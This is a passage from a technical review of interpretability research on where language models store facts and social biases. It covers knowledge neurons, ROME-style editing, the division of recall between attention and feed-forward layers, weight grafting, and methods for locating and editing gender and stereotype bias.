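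Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used this method to train models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Training on biology articles updated only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the weights.

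Six models differed in how much of their training used masking, from none to all of it. The more masking a model had, the further apart its representations of biology and other subjects became. Three unlearning methods were then applied to every model, without information about which weights were reserved. For the same amount of forgetting, the best-separated models lost roughly a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the ordinarily trained model under two of the methods. Under the third, the ordinarily trained model lost about 1.3 times as much as the best-separated models, and the results overlapped within their margins of error.

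This finding is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, because an unlearning method may gain little from knowing where information is stored and still cause less damage if that information shares less of the network with everything else. Wybitul and colleagues caution that masking could also have changed other properties of the models, so they cannot attribute the whole improvement to separation.

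In the same series, the model trained without any masking had the least separation between biology and the other subjects, which hints that ordinary training on the same articles does not separate subjects as far as masking does. The masked models show that the architecture allows knowledge to be confined to chosen weights, but they are not evidence that standard training confines it.

### From planted knowledge to ordinary knowledge

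Chang, Lee and Boglioni and their colleagues all planted knowledge in models that had already learned language, and Chang's and Lee's teams froze the rest of the network while doing so. In ordinary pretraining, all the weights adapt to one another as the model is trained on a fact many times in different contexts. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result holds for models trained that way. They chose 10% of the columns partly because the model then learned about as well as it did with all its weights free to change. This makes the setting less artificial, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for ordinary pretraining.

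The planted locations were also random, whereas ordinary training might favour certain places. If training tends to store facts about a subject in the middle feed-forward layers, a method that targets those layers could work on natural facts and fail on planted ones. The poor precision scores in LACUNA are therefore weak evidence against such a method.

The finding that changing the wrong weights works as well as changing the right ones probably carries over better to ordinary models. One part of a network can cancel another part's contribution as long as contributions are added together, as they are in every standard transformer. An ordinary model is also likely to spread a fact more widely than a model that could store it in only a tenth of its columns. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that storage in ordinary models may not be very localised, and suggest confining sensitive data to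 particular weights during training instead of searching for it afterwards.

The kind of knowledge tested also limits the conclusions. These researchers planted single sentences, invented biographies and artificial facts, or separated a whole school subject. None of them planted a stereotype, which a model learns from many texts that seldom state it.

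## Are facts held in feed-forward layers, in attention, or across both?

Ordinary training leaves no record of which weights store a fact, so researchers have to infer where facts are stored from the behaviour of finished models. The earliest detailed account is that they are stored in the feed-forward layers, and even in particular neurons.

### Neurons as entries in a memory

Written out in full, the sum over a feed-forward layer's neurons is

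$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i.$$

Here k_i is row i of the first matrix and determines which inputs activate neuron i. As before, v_i is the neuron's column of the down-projection matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues called k_i a key and v_i a value in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). They found neurons that responded to patterns a person could name, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a". In ROME, the key is instead the whole vector of neuron activations, so one association can involve thousands of neurons.

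Dai, Dong and colleagues went further in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They claimed that a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, depends on two to five neurons, typically in the top layers. To find these neurons, they scored how much each one contributes to the right answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, give a formula for the score, which in slightly simpler notation is

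$$\alpha_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{dP}{da}(\gamma \bar a_i)\, d\gamma.$$

Here ā_i is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and P(a) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is fixed at a. The integral adds up the small changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to its normal value, so the score equals P(ā_i) − P(0). A neuron therefore scores highly if removing only that neuron would make the right answer much less likely.

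When Dai and colleagues switched off the neurons they had found, the right answer became less likely and the probabilities of other words hardly changed. However, the search found few neurons partly because of its settings. Niu and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, keep the neurons that reach 20% of the highest score on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjust the 70% threshold until two to five neurons remain. Such a search could return only a few neurons even for a fact that depends on thousands.

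The edits also often failed. Niu and colleagues report that when Yao and colleagues tested them in 2023, changing the selected neurons produced the new answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

### How one layer could hold many facts

Giving each fact its own neuron would also waste a lot of space. Suppose a layer has to link each of F names to one of V answers. There are V^F ways to do this, so the layer needs to store F log₂ V bits. With a million possible answers, that is about 20 bits per fact. But in a gated feed-forward layer whose token vectors have 4,096 entries, a single neuron has 12,288 weights.

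Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show that a feed-forward layer can store facts far more efficiently when the facts share neurons. They calculate the layer's weights from a list of facts, without training. With W weights, the layer can store a number of facts proportional to W / log W, which is the fastest growth that information theory allows. For the same number of facts, their best version needs 10 to 104 times fewer weights than an earlier construction.

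Their layer extends Kohonen's memory. For an input z, the output is

$$H(z) = \sum_i v_i\, K(k_i, z),$$

where K measures how similar z is to each stored key. If z is the key for Canada, the term for Canada supplies the signal and the other terms add interference. The layer has stored the fact if the right answer scores higher than every alternative, and the smallest such lead across all facts is called the margin. With m neurons, token vectors of d entries, and keys and values that point evenly in all directions, the margin is at least

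$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}},$$

where C is a constant. Adding facts increases the interference, and adding neurons reduces it. When keys or values cluster together, as they do in real models, fewer facts fit.

The margin must also be well above zero because attention delivers an imperfect version of the key. Garcia and colleagues tested this by inserting a trained fact-storing layer into a small transformer. The layer could retrieve every fact from a clean key before the whole model could answer reliably.

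These results show that feed-forward layers have enough capacity to store the facts, but not that ordinary training stores them there. Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild technical condition, any feed-forward layer can be rewritten as a memory of its own inputs and outputs. This includes layers that play no part in recalling facts.

The sharing of neurons in this construction resembles superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Switching off one neuron then slightly weakens many features without removing any. Superposition is therefore a serious problem for the idea of knowledge neurons, but much less of one for ROME, which changes how a matrix responds to a whole pattern of activations.

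Even when a single layer holds all the facts, editing it can be difficult. In one test, Garcia and colleagues corrected facts almost perfectly by replacing the whole layer with a newly built one, but existing editing methods scored as low as about 30% when they had to change a tenth of the facts.

### The same search finds grammar

Niu and colleagues applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The search found one neuron for plurals, which appeared for every noun tested with "these" or "those". Another neuron appeared for 93% of the nouns tested with "this" and 75% of those tested with "that". Both were in the top layers, where the same search also locates facts.

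Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of other plural words too, such as "several" and "both". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but does not require one ("scattered rioting" is correct). The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, not only a grammatical rule. Switching it off rarely changed the model's choice between the two sentences. In the test with the largest effect, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%.

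ROME edits were much more effective on the edited prompt, but they carried over poorly to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit to GPT-2 XL that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". When Niu and colleagues tested larger sets of facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2, at least 96% of edits succeeded on the original prompt, but scores for reversed statements and synonyms were much lower.

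"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. This depends on a strict definition of knowledge. A pattern that leads the model from Canada to Ottawa is still an association, even if the model cannot use it to get from Ottawa to Canada.

The failure on reversed statements may have another explanation. Language models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to learn it in the other, which Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse in 2023. The links from Canada to Ottawa and from Ottawa to Canada may therefore be separate associations. If so, changing one would leave the other intact, wherever the model stores them.

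The grammar result is harder to dismiss because it shows that the search finds nothing specific to facts. Feed-forward layers could still store both facts and grammar, but finding a few influential neurons for a fact is weak evidence that the model stores it in a dedicated place.

### Reworded prompts and spare copies

If a few neurons store a fact, then different wordings of the same question should lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA 2 (7B) and LLaMA 3 (8B). For each fact, they ran the search on several wordings and calculated

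$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}.$$

A fact counted as inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. All three search methods classified 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA 2 and 77% in LLaMA 3 as inconsistent. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the overlap was generally low. In LLaMA 3, even the "consistent" facts had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.03 for the others.

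Editing experiments had similar results. Chen and colleagues tried to erase facts from LLaMA 3 by setting to zero the weights of the neurons found for one wording. The score for how well the erasure carried over to other wordings was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons found for any of the wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a standard measure of prediction error, also roughly doubled.

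Chen and colleagues propose that neurons correspond to questions, not facts, and that attention selects which neurons to use for a particular question. The results could also arise because the search finds neurons in the top layers, where the model has already combined the subject with the rest of the prompt, so different wordings can easily activate different neurons. ROME instead edits at the last token of the subject's name, where the model's state cannot depend on any words that follow. This may be one reason its edits carry over to many paraphrases.

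A model may also store a fact in more than one place. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, grouped the neurons found for each fact according to how strongly they were connected. They called a set of groups degenerate knowledge neurons if each group could produce the answer without the others. In GPT-2, switching off some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the answer by 9% on average, while switching off all of them lowered it by 56%.

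The researchers chose groups that worked on their own, so the method itself produces some of this difference. But the result shows that more than one group can supply some facts. It also reveals a weakness in the attribution score used to find knowledge neurons. If either of two neurons can supply the answer, removing one has little effect, so both can receive low scores.

### One fact from name to answer

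None of this explains what attention does. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how information moves through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J as they complete factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (correct answer: "Apple"). The measurements are averages over about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly.

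First, early feed-forward layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name, here "Music". Geva and colleagues converted the model's internal state at this token into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as if it were the final state. They counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. The top tokens for Iron Man, for example, included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off ten early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL at this position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

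Next, attention carries information about the relation into the last token of the prompt, here "by". Geva and colleagues tested this step by blocking attention from the last token to the words outside the name, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%.

In later layers, the last token attends to the name, and attention extracts the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking attention to the name in these layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer ranked the model's final answer above every other token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers.

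Attention here raises an answer that was not yet prominent. When an attention layer's top token was the final answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the state at the end of the subject's name, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For the Beats Music prompt, this would mean that early feed-forward layers make "Apple" one of many available possibilities, and attention makes it stand out.

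Attention weights may also store some of the link between subject and answer. Together, a head's value and output matrices determine what it adds to the final state when it attends to a given token. Geva and colleagues multiplied these matrices and checked whether the answer was among the product's ten strongest results for any token of the subject's name. Among cases where attention extracted the answer, they found a head that passed this test in 30.2% for GPT-2 XL and 39.3% for GPT-J. The mappings in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 heads. The test is approximate because it applies the matrices to the original token vectors, while a head in the running model receives states that earlier layers have changed.

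The early stage still matters, because attention extracted the answer up to 50% less often when Geva and colleagues replaced the states at the name with less processed ones from earlier layers. Feed-forward layers and attention therefore both contribute in these models, which fits the two sites identified by causal tracing in GPT-2 XL. However, Choe and colleagues' traces of Qwen suggest that the division between them varies across models.

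### When several contributions add up

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes factual recall as additive, with several mechanisms contributing to the same answer. This makes storage harder to locate, as an invented example shows. Suppose one component responds to "Beats Music" and adds 3 points each to the scores for "Apple" and "headphones". Another responds to "is owned by" and adds 2 points each to "Apple" and "Google". "Apple" wins with 5 points, although either component alone would leave it tied with another answer.

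No single component chooses "Apple". Changing either component could change the answer, although neither holds the whole association. Changing the component for "is owned by" could also change the answers for many other companies.

### Moving weights instead of activations

The experiments on Beats Music and similar prompts changed activations or blocked parts of the computation, so they could not directly show which weights had learned a particular fact. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) trained four small models, with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, on invented facts about which actors had appeared together. They then ran the original model but swapped in the newly trained weights at selected tokens, or only in selected components. The rest of the computation ran normally, so they could see which of the changed weights were enough to produce the new fact.

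One test prompt was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". Using the new weights only at the actor's name and the last token gave nearly the same accuracy as using them everywhere. Using them at every position except those two gave almost no correct answers. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

Nief and colleagues conclude that a model can recall a fact in two ways. In the enrichment route, it adds information about an actor's co-star while processing the actor's name. In the recall route, it retrieves the co-star at the last token, even if it added nothing new at the name. Some prompts needed both routes, and for others one was enough.

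The recall route was much stronger in Gemma 1.1 and Llama 3.2 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. When the last token kept its original weights and all other tokens used the new ones, GPT-2 XL did far better than the other three models, which gave almost no correct answers. GPT-2 XL is one of the two models used in the original tracing work and in the three-step account of Geva and colleagues, so those studies may have overstated the importance of what happens at the subject's name.

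Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to find which components mattered for the recall route. They trained one version of each model on actor pairs in both orders and another on pairs in only one order. The second version learned how sentences about co-stars work, but could not answer when the names appeared in the opposite order. The researchers then swapped some of the first version's weights into the second at the last token.

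In Gemma and Llama, transferring only the feed-forward layers and the attention output matrices produced nearly the full effect. Adding the other attention matrices made little difference, and most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. This suggests that much of attention learns how to look up a co-star in general, while the output matrices and late feed-forward layers learn the specific name.

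This result can be reconciled with the 2023 study, in which attention mattered more than feed-forward layers for extracting an answer. Blocking attention removes both the general lookup mechanism and any specific facts stored in the attention weights, whereas weight grafting can keep the general mechanism in place while testing where the new fact was stored.

These results may not apply to facts that models learn during their original training. Most of the training texts in these experiments followed simple templates, and each fact appeared in only about ten examples. Nief and colleagues also trained Gemma on rewritten Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films. The name and the last token together were again nearly sufficient, but each route alone was weaker.

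### Features instead of neurons

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, look for facts in the features of sparse transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate feed-forward layers. A transcoder has many features, but only a few are active at a time. This is meant to avoid superposition by making each feature more likely to represent one concept.

Researchers traced which features contributed to the answer for 1,000 CounterFact facts in Gemma 2 (2B) and Qwen3 (8B). About half of these features were active at the last token of the prompt, and more than 75% were active at either that token or the last token of the subject's name. Features at the name were mostly in early layers, while those at the end of the prompt were mostly in middle and later layers. This pattern again resembles the enrichment and recall routes, now in newer models and with facts from their original training.

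Many of the features were not specific to one fact. For example, prompts about the native languages of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart, both Dutch speakers, activated the same two features in later layers. Both features promoted the names of several languages, but Dutch was not among the top five for either. These features seem to help the model answer with a language, while something else makes it choose Dutch.

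Features at the last token of the name were more specific. In Qwen3, their average overlap was 0.59 between two wordings of the same fact and 0.16 between facts about different subjects. When Liu and colleagues included features at every token, the figures were 0.26 and 0.30. The search for knowledge neurons found variation between wordings, and much of it may therefore arise after the model has processed the name.

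However, the features at the name may identify only the subject. The comparison used facts about different subjects, so it does not show whether the features can distinguish two facts about the same subject, such as who owns Beats Music and when it was founded. The method also cannot show how much attention contributes, because it looks for features only in feed-forward layers.

SCAN uses these features for editing without changing the model's weights. When it detects a similar set of features in a new prompt, it adds a stored correction to the model's activations. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen3 gave the new answer for 98% of paraphrases with SCAN, compared with 26% with AlphaEdit. The new facts are in SCAN's stored corrections, so this result does not show where the model stores the old ones.

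### What an edit to one matrix can change

Suppose an editor uses ROME to make Sony the owner of Beats Music. The edit changes the output of one feed-forward matrix at the token "Music", and the new output only has to outweigh whatever still favours "Apple". That could include other early feed-forward layers, attention heads that map "Beats" to "Apple", and late feed-forward layers that retrieve "Apple" at the end of the prompt. MEMIT also works from the state at the end of the subject's name, so it does not directly target retrieval at the end of the prompt either.

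This can explain why edits at the name work well even in models that seem to rely heavily on the last token. In three of the four models Nief and colleagues tested, using the newly trained weights at every token except the last was not enough to recall a new fact. Yet Datta and colleagues changed nearly every CounterFact answer in LLaMA 2 and Gemma 3 with edits based on the state at the subject's name. Ordinary fine-tuning can divide a new fact between the two routes, whereas ROME optimizes its new value so that the unedited later layers produce the new answer. Editing a single matrix can therefore change the answer to a prompt even if the model normally recalls the fact mostly through other weights.

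## Where do social biases sit in a language model?

Social bias was one of the first things studied with activation patching. In 2020, two years before ROME, Vig and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 that lead it to predict "she" after reading "nurse", in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They borrowed mediation analysis from statistics, where it splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not.

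### Direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that". Let y be the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype (here "he") divided by the probability of the one that fits it. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises y, and the total effect of the replacement is

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1.$$

Now choose one component z, such as a neuron, as the mediator. For the indirect effect, the prompt still says "nurse", but z takes the value it has when the prompt says "man". For the direct effect, the prompt says "man" and z keeps its value for "nurse":

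$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{direct effect} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1.$$

As an invented example, suppose y is 0.2 for "nurse" and 10 for "man". The total effect is then 49. If copying one neuron's value raises y from 0.2 to 0.3, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.5, or about 1% of the total.

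The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. To test attention heads, the researchers used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and swapped the pronoun. The effects were concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, about ten of the 144 heads together had as much effect as all 144. The two tests therefore located the effects in different parts of the same model, but they also used different sentences and replaced different words.

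The neuron results are also limited because "man" is male by definition. A neuron that passes on the difference between "nurse" and "man" may therefore carry information about gender in general, and may have nothing to do with what the model has learned about nurses.

### Separating stereotype from meaning

Limisiewicz and colleagues designed their bias measure to keep these two things apart. They used a list of professions in which each word has two scores from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The factual score x_f reflects the word's meaning, and the stereotype score x_s reflects what people associate with it. "Lifeguard" has a factual score of 0 and a stereotype score of 0.6. The researchers put the professions into prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and fitted the regression

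$$p(\text{he}) - p(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b.$$

In LLaMA 7B, the stereotype coefficient a_s was 0.235, the factual coefficient a_f was 0.320, and b was 0.072. The model relied more on meaning than on stereotype, and it generally leaned towards "he". For a lifeguard, the regression predicts a lead for "he" of 0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072, or about 21 percentage points. On the prompt above, the actual lead was 15 points.

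They then ran causal tracing by adding noise to the profession, restoring the output of one feed-forward layer at one token, and refitting the regression after each restoration. The regression fitted best when they restored layers 0 to 5 at the profession or layers 18 to 25 at the last token of the prompt. They chose the later site for their edit, DAMA, because it seemed to carry less information about factual gender. DAMA's projection covers layers 21 to 29, so it only partly overlaps that site. A limited search over settings also guided the choice.

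| Measure in LLaMA 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype coefficient | 0.235 | −0.005 |
| Factual coefficient | 0.320 | 0.038 |
| General lean towards "he" | 0.072 | −0.006 |
| WinoBias gap (percentage points) | 40.3 | 31.5 |
| StereoSet preference for stereotypes | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 26.1 | 28.9 |

WinoBias tests whether a model can tell which of two people a pronoun refers to. Its measure of bias is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it. StereoSet records how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, so an unbiased model would score 50%.

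The edit removed the stereotype effect on pronouns after professions it had not used, but it also removed most of the factual effect. For example, the probability of "he" after "The boy stayed up because" fell from 54% to 9%. The bias shrank much less on the other two tests.

The model's abilities declined only slightly at this size. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. In LLaMA 65B, however, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 67.7%, while the stereotype coefficient only fell from 0.249 to 0.185.

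### Editing at the occupation

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, chose the earlier site. They traced GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on 1,000 sentences about occupations, restoring ten feed-forward or attention layers at a time. They measured bias as the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she". This does not separate stereotypes from a general preference for one pronoun, since a model that favours "he" equally for nurses and mechanics also gets a high score.

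Feed-forward layers near the bottom of the model had strong effects at the last token of the occupation, and attention layers near the top had strong effects at the last token of the sentence. In GPT-2 XL, some feed-forward layers near the top also had an effect. When the researchers held the feed-forward outputs at their damaged values, the states in the bottom layers lost their effect, as they had in the 2022 experiments on facts.

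Their edit resembles MEMIT. For each of 299 occupations, they optimised an output at the occupation's last token that gave "he" and "she" equal probability and left the probabilities of other words unchanged. They then spread the change over the down-projection matrices of layers 3 to 8. To check their trace, they also applied the edit to higher layers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, on a set of occupation prompts.

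| Layers edited | GPT-J | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 24.0 |
| Bottom (3–8) | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Middle (13–18) | 12.8 | 12.3 |
| Top (21–26 in GPT-J, 25–30 in LLaMA) | 23.1 | 18.0 |

After the bottom edit, both models' scores on seven tests of general ability stayed within two points of their original values. In LLaMA 7B, part of the improvement came from making both pronouns less likely. Their combined probability fell from 32% to 23%, but the gap between them shrank far more.

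The advantage of the bottom layers is weak evidence for Cai and colleagues' trace, though they treat it as confirmation. Their edit targets the occupation's token, and a change made there in layer 25 has few attention layers left to carry it to the end of the sentence. The bottom layers would therefore have this advantage wherever the model stored the bias. DAMA succeeded in roughly the same top layers of the same model because its projection acts on every token, including the last one, where the model predicts the pronoun.

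### Comparing whole sentences

In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used StereoSet, which covers race and religion as well as gender. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft" as the stereotyped word, "determined" as its opposite and "fish" as a meaningless one. They trained small editor networks that take the gradient of a bias measure and return a change to a model's weights. The training objective pushes the stereotyped and opposite sentences towards equal probability, with an added term to keep the meaningless sentence's probability unchanged.

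Their causal traces showed that feed-forward layers in both the bottom and upper blocks had a strong influence. They edited layers in both places and reported the best results, which all came from the upper blocks. The best results for gender were as follows.

| Model | Blocks edited | Stereotype preference before | After | Change in language score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Last three | 65.6% | 49.4% | −8.8 |
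| Gemma 2B | Second to last | 69.3% | 48.6% | −4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Last three | 70.2% | 46.2% | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last two | 72.3% | 49.2% | −13.4 |

The language score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one. Llama 3's score fell from 95.8% to about 82%, although Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language ability as little to none. The model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, but most other benchmark scores changed by less than two points.

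The near-perfect stereotype scores also need qualifying, because they were measured on sentences that helped to shape the edit. The editor networks produce a new edit for each batch of test sentences. When the researchers replaced the key words with synonyms, the results were mixed. Mistral's gender score, for example, went from 48.2% to 58.2%, further from the ideal 50%.

Edits to the bottom blocks damaged the language score more, especially in Mistral and Llama 3. The researchers suggest that bottom layers handle basic linguistic patterns and upper layers handle meaning, which includes bias. They also point out that early changes pass through every later block and can grow. This second explanation is enough to account for the result, wherever the bias is stored.

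### Looking for bias neurons

Two studies from 2026 searched for single neurons. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, compared each unit's activation in GPT-2 small on the stereotyped, opposite and unrelated words in StereoSet. The score was the average of two ratios:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{\text{stereotype}}}{a_{\text{opposite}}} + \frac{a_{\text{stereotype}}}{a_{\text{unrelated}}}\right).$$

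The 200 highest-scoring feed-forward features came from all 12 layers, with the most in layer 4 (33) and the fewest in layer 0 (8). The 200 highest-scoring attention features were also spread across layers, with a peak of 30 in layer 0. Some scores exceeded 700,000. Each score is a ratio, which becomes huge when its denominator is near zero, so many of these features may have barely activated on one of the other words.

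The ablations fit that suspicion. D'Souza switched off the top 100 units of each kind one at a time. The likelihood of the stereotyped sentence fell by 0.03% or less on average, and it rose in 41% to 51% of cases.

A second experiment examined neurons inside attention heads in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. A classifier trained on the heads' outputs distinguished stereotyped sentences from their opposites with 73% accuracy in GPT-2 and 80% in Llama. Removing about 5% of the neurons from the classifier's input reduced its accuracy to chance. Switching off the most important neurons in the models themselves barely changed their preference for stereotyped sentences on StereoSet, which went from 56.0% to 55.9% in GPT-2 and from 58.2% to 57.7% in Llama.

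So the neurons that are enough to decode a stereotype are either not the ones that produce it or only some of them. D'Souza suggests that the stereotype is a direction in the running total to which many neurons contribute, and that removing some neurons leaves the contributions of the others in place. A classifier that used only GPT-2's word embeddings also reached 73%, so it may have learned which words tend to be stereotyped (such as "dirty" rather than "clean") without detecting any link between the word and the group.

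Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, got much larger effects from switching neurons off. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. In their more successful search, they gave the model a sentence such as "___ are always too sensitive about things" and measured the gap between the probabilities of "Women" and "Men". They then scored each feed-forward neuron as in the search for knowledge neurons, but by its effect on this gap instead of on one answer's probability.

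The neurons it selected were mostly in the top layers. The researchers tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about two people in which the text doesn't give enough information to answer. A model's bias score there is

$$(1 - \text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{biased}} + n_{\text{other}}} - 1\right),$$

where the two counts are of answers that name the stereotyped person and the other person. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama, from 0.60 to 0.47 in Gemma and from 0.39 to 0.29 in Olmo. A second method, which picked neurons that fired mainly on one kind of biased text, lowered it by only 1% to 20%.

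These neurons came from one dataset and worked on another, which is better evidence than a score on the original sentences. But a model that picks one of the two people at random also has a bias score of zero, so the score can fall because the model is less capable or because it is less biased.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Dataset | Metric | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 | Occupation prompts; ambiguous pronouns | Ratio of two continuations | Neurons in the embeddings and first layer; heads in middle layers |
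| Limisiewicz and colleagues | LLaMA | Profession prompts | Regression on the pronoun gap | Early feed-forward layers at the profession; mid-upper ones at the last token |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Sentences about occupations | Size of the pronoun gap | Bottom feed-forward layers at the occupation; top attention at the last token |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 | StereoSet | Preference between whole sentences | Bottom and upper feed-forward layers; best edits in upper ones |
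| D'Souza | GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 | StereoSet | Activation ratios (GPT-2 only); classifier accuracy | Spread over all layers; a small share of attention neurons |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Olmo 3 | CrowS-Pairs (paired sentences) | Gap between two group names | Mostly top feed-forward layers |

Much of the apparent conflict between Limisiewicz's team and Cai's team comes from token position. Both teams traced bias to an early site at the occupation and a late site at the end of the prompt, like the two sites for facts, but each team edited a different one. They do disagree about whether feed-forward layers or attention matter most at the late site. The reason is unclear because Cai's team restored ten layers at once, Limisiewicz's team restored one, and they used different models.

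The metric probably explains why work on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs locates bias in the upper layers. Both measures depend on the probability the model assigns to particular words, which the top layers at the preceding token influence most directly. The original search for knowledge neurons also picked top layers, for both facts and grammatical number. Since these methods point to the same layers for facts, grammatical number and social bias, they may be detecting how close a layer is to the output.

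Activation ratios and classifiers don't measure the model's output, so they can find a difference in layers that have no influence on the bias. D'Souza's ablations suggest that this happened.

Differences between models are harder to judge because almost every team used its own models and its own metric, so the best comparisons come from within single studies. Limisiewicz and colleagues found similar patterns in four sizes of LLaMA, shifted in proportion to the number of layers. Using identical methods, Cai and colleagues found that the top feed-forward layers were active in GPT-2 XL but less so in GPT-J. The choice of model therefore makes some difference, but these results don't show that it could move a bias from the bottom layers to the top.

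### What a ranking of heads measures

Another group of methods ranks attention heads by how much they contribute to biased answers and switches off the highest-ranked ones. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, audited one of these methods, DiffHeads (Han et al., 2026). DiffHeads prompts a model to choose between two social groups ("Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women?"), either directly or after reasoning step by step. A response counts as unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines. The method scores each head separately on the unfair and fair responses, then switches off the heads that rank highly only on the unfair ones.

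Alam repeated this on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 60 questions to find out whether the head scores were related to bias. The behaviour was easy to reproduce. Qwen gave unfair answers 80% of the time when it answered directly and 22.5% of the time when it reasoned first, and Llama's figures were similar.

Alam built a control map from the same data by comparing long responses with short ones, regardless of fairness. Across all heads, this map correlated with the fairness map at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. The correlations are negative because unfair answers, which pick a group, tend to be shorter than answers that decline to pick one and explain why. Nine of the top ten "bias heads" in Qwen, and eight of ten in Llama, were among the ten heads most associated with short responses. Several further checks gave similar results, so the bias heads appeared to reflect short responses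 rather than bias.

Alam then tested that explanation and rejected it. Alam gave one model the same questions with two more instructions, one asking for a detailed explanation and one for a single short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which the original data mostly lacked. The correlations within each prompt style, using the same ten selected heads, were as follows.

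| Prompt style | Head score and length | Head score and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | +0.387 |
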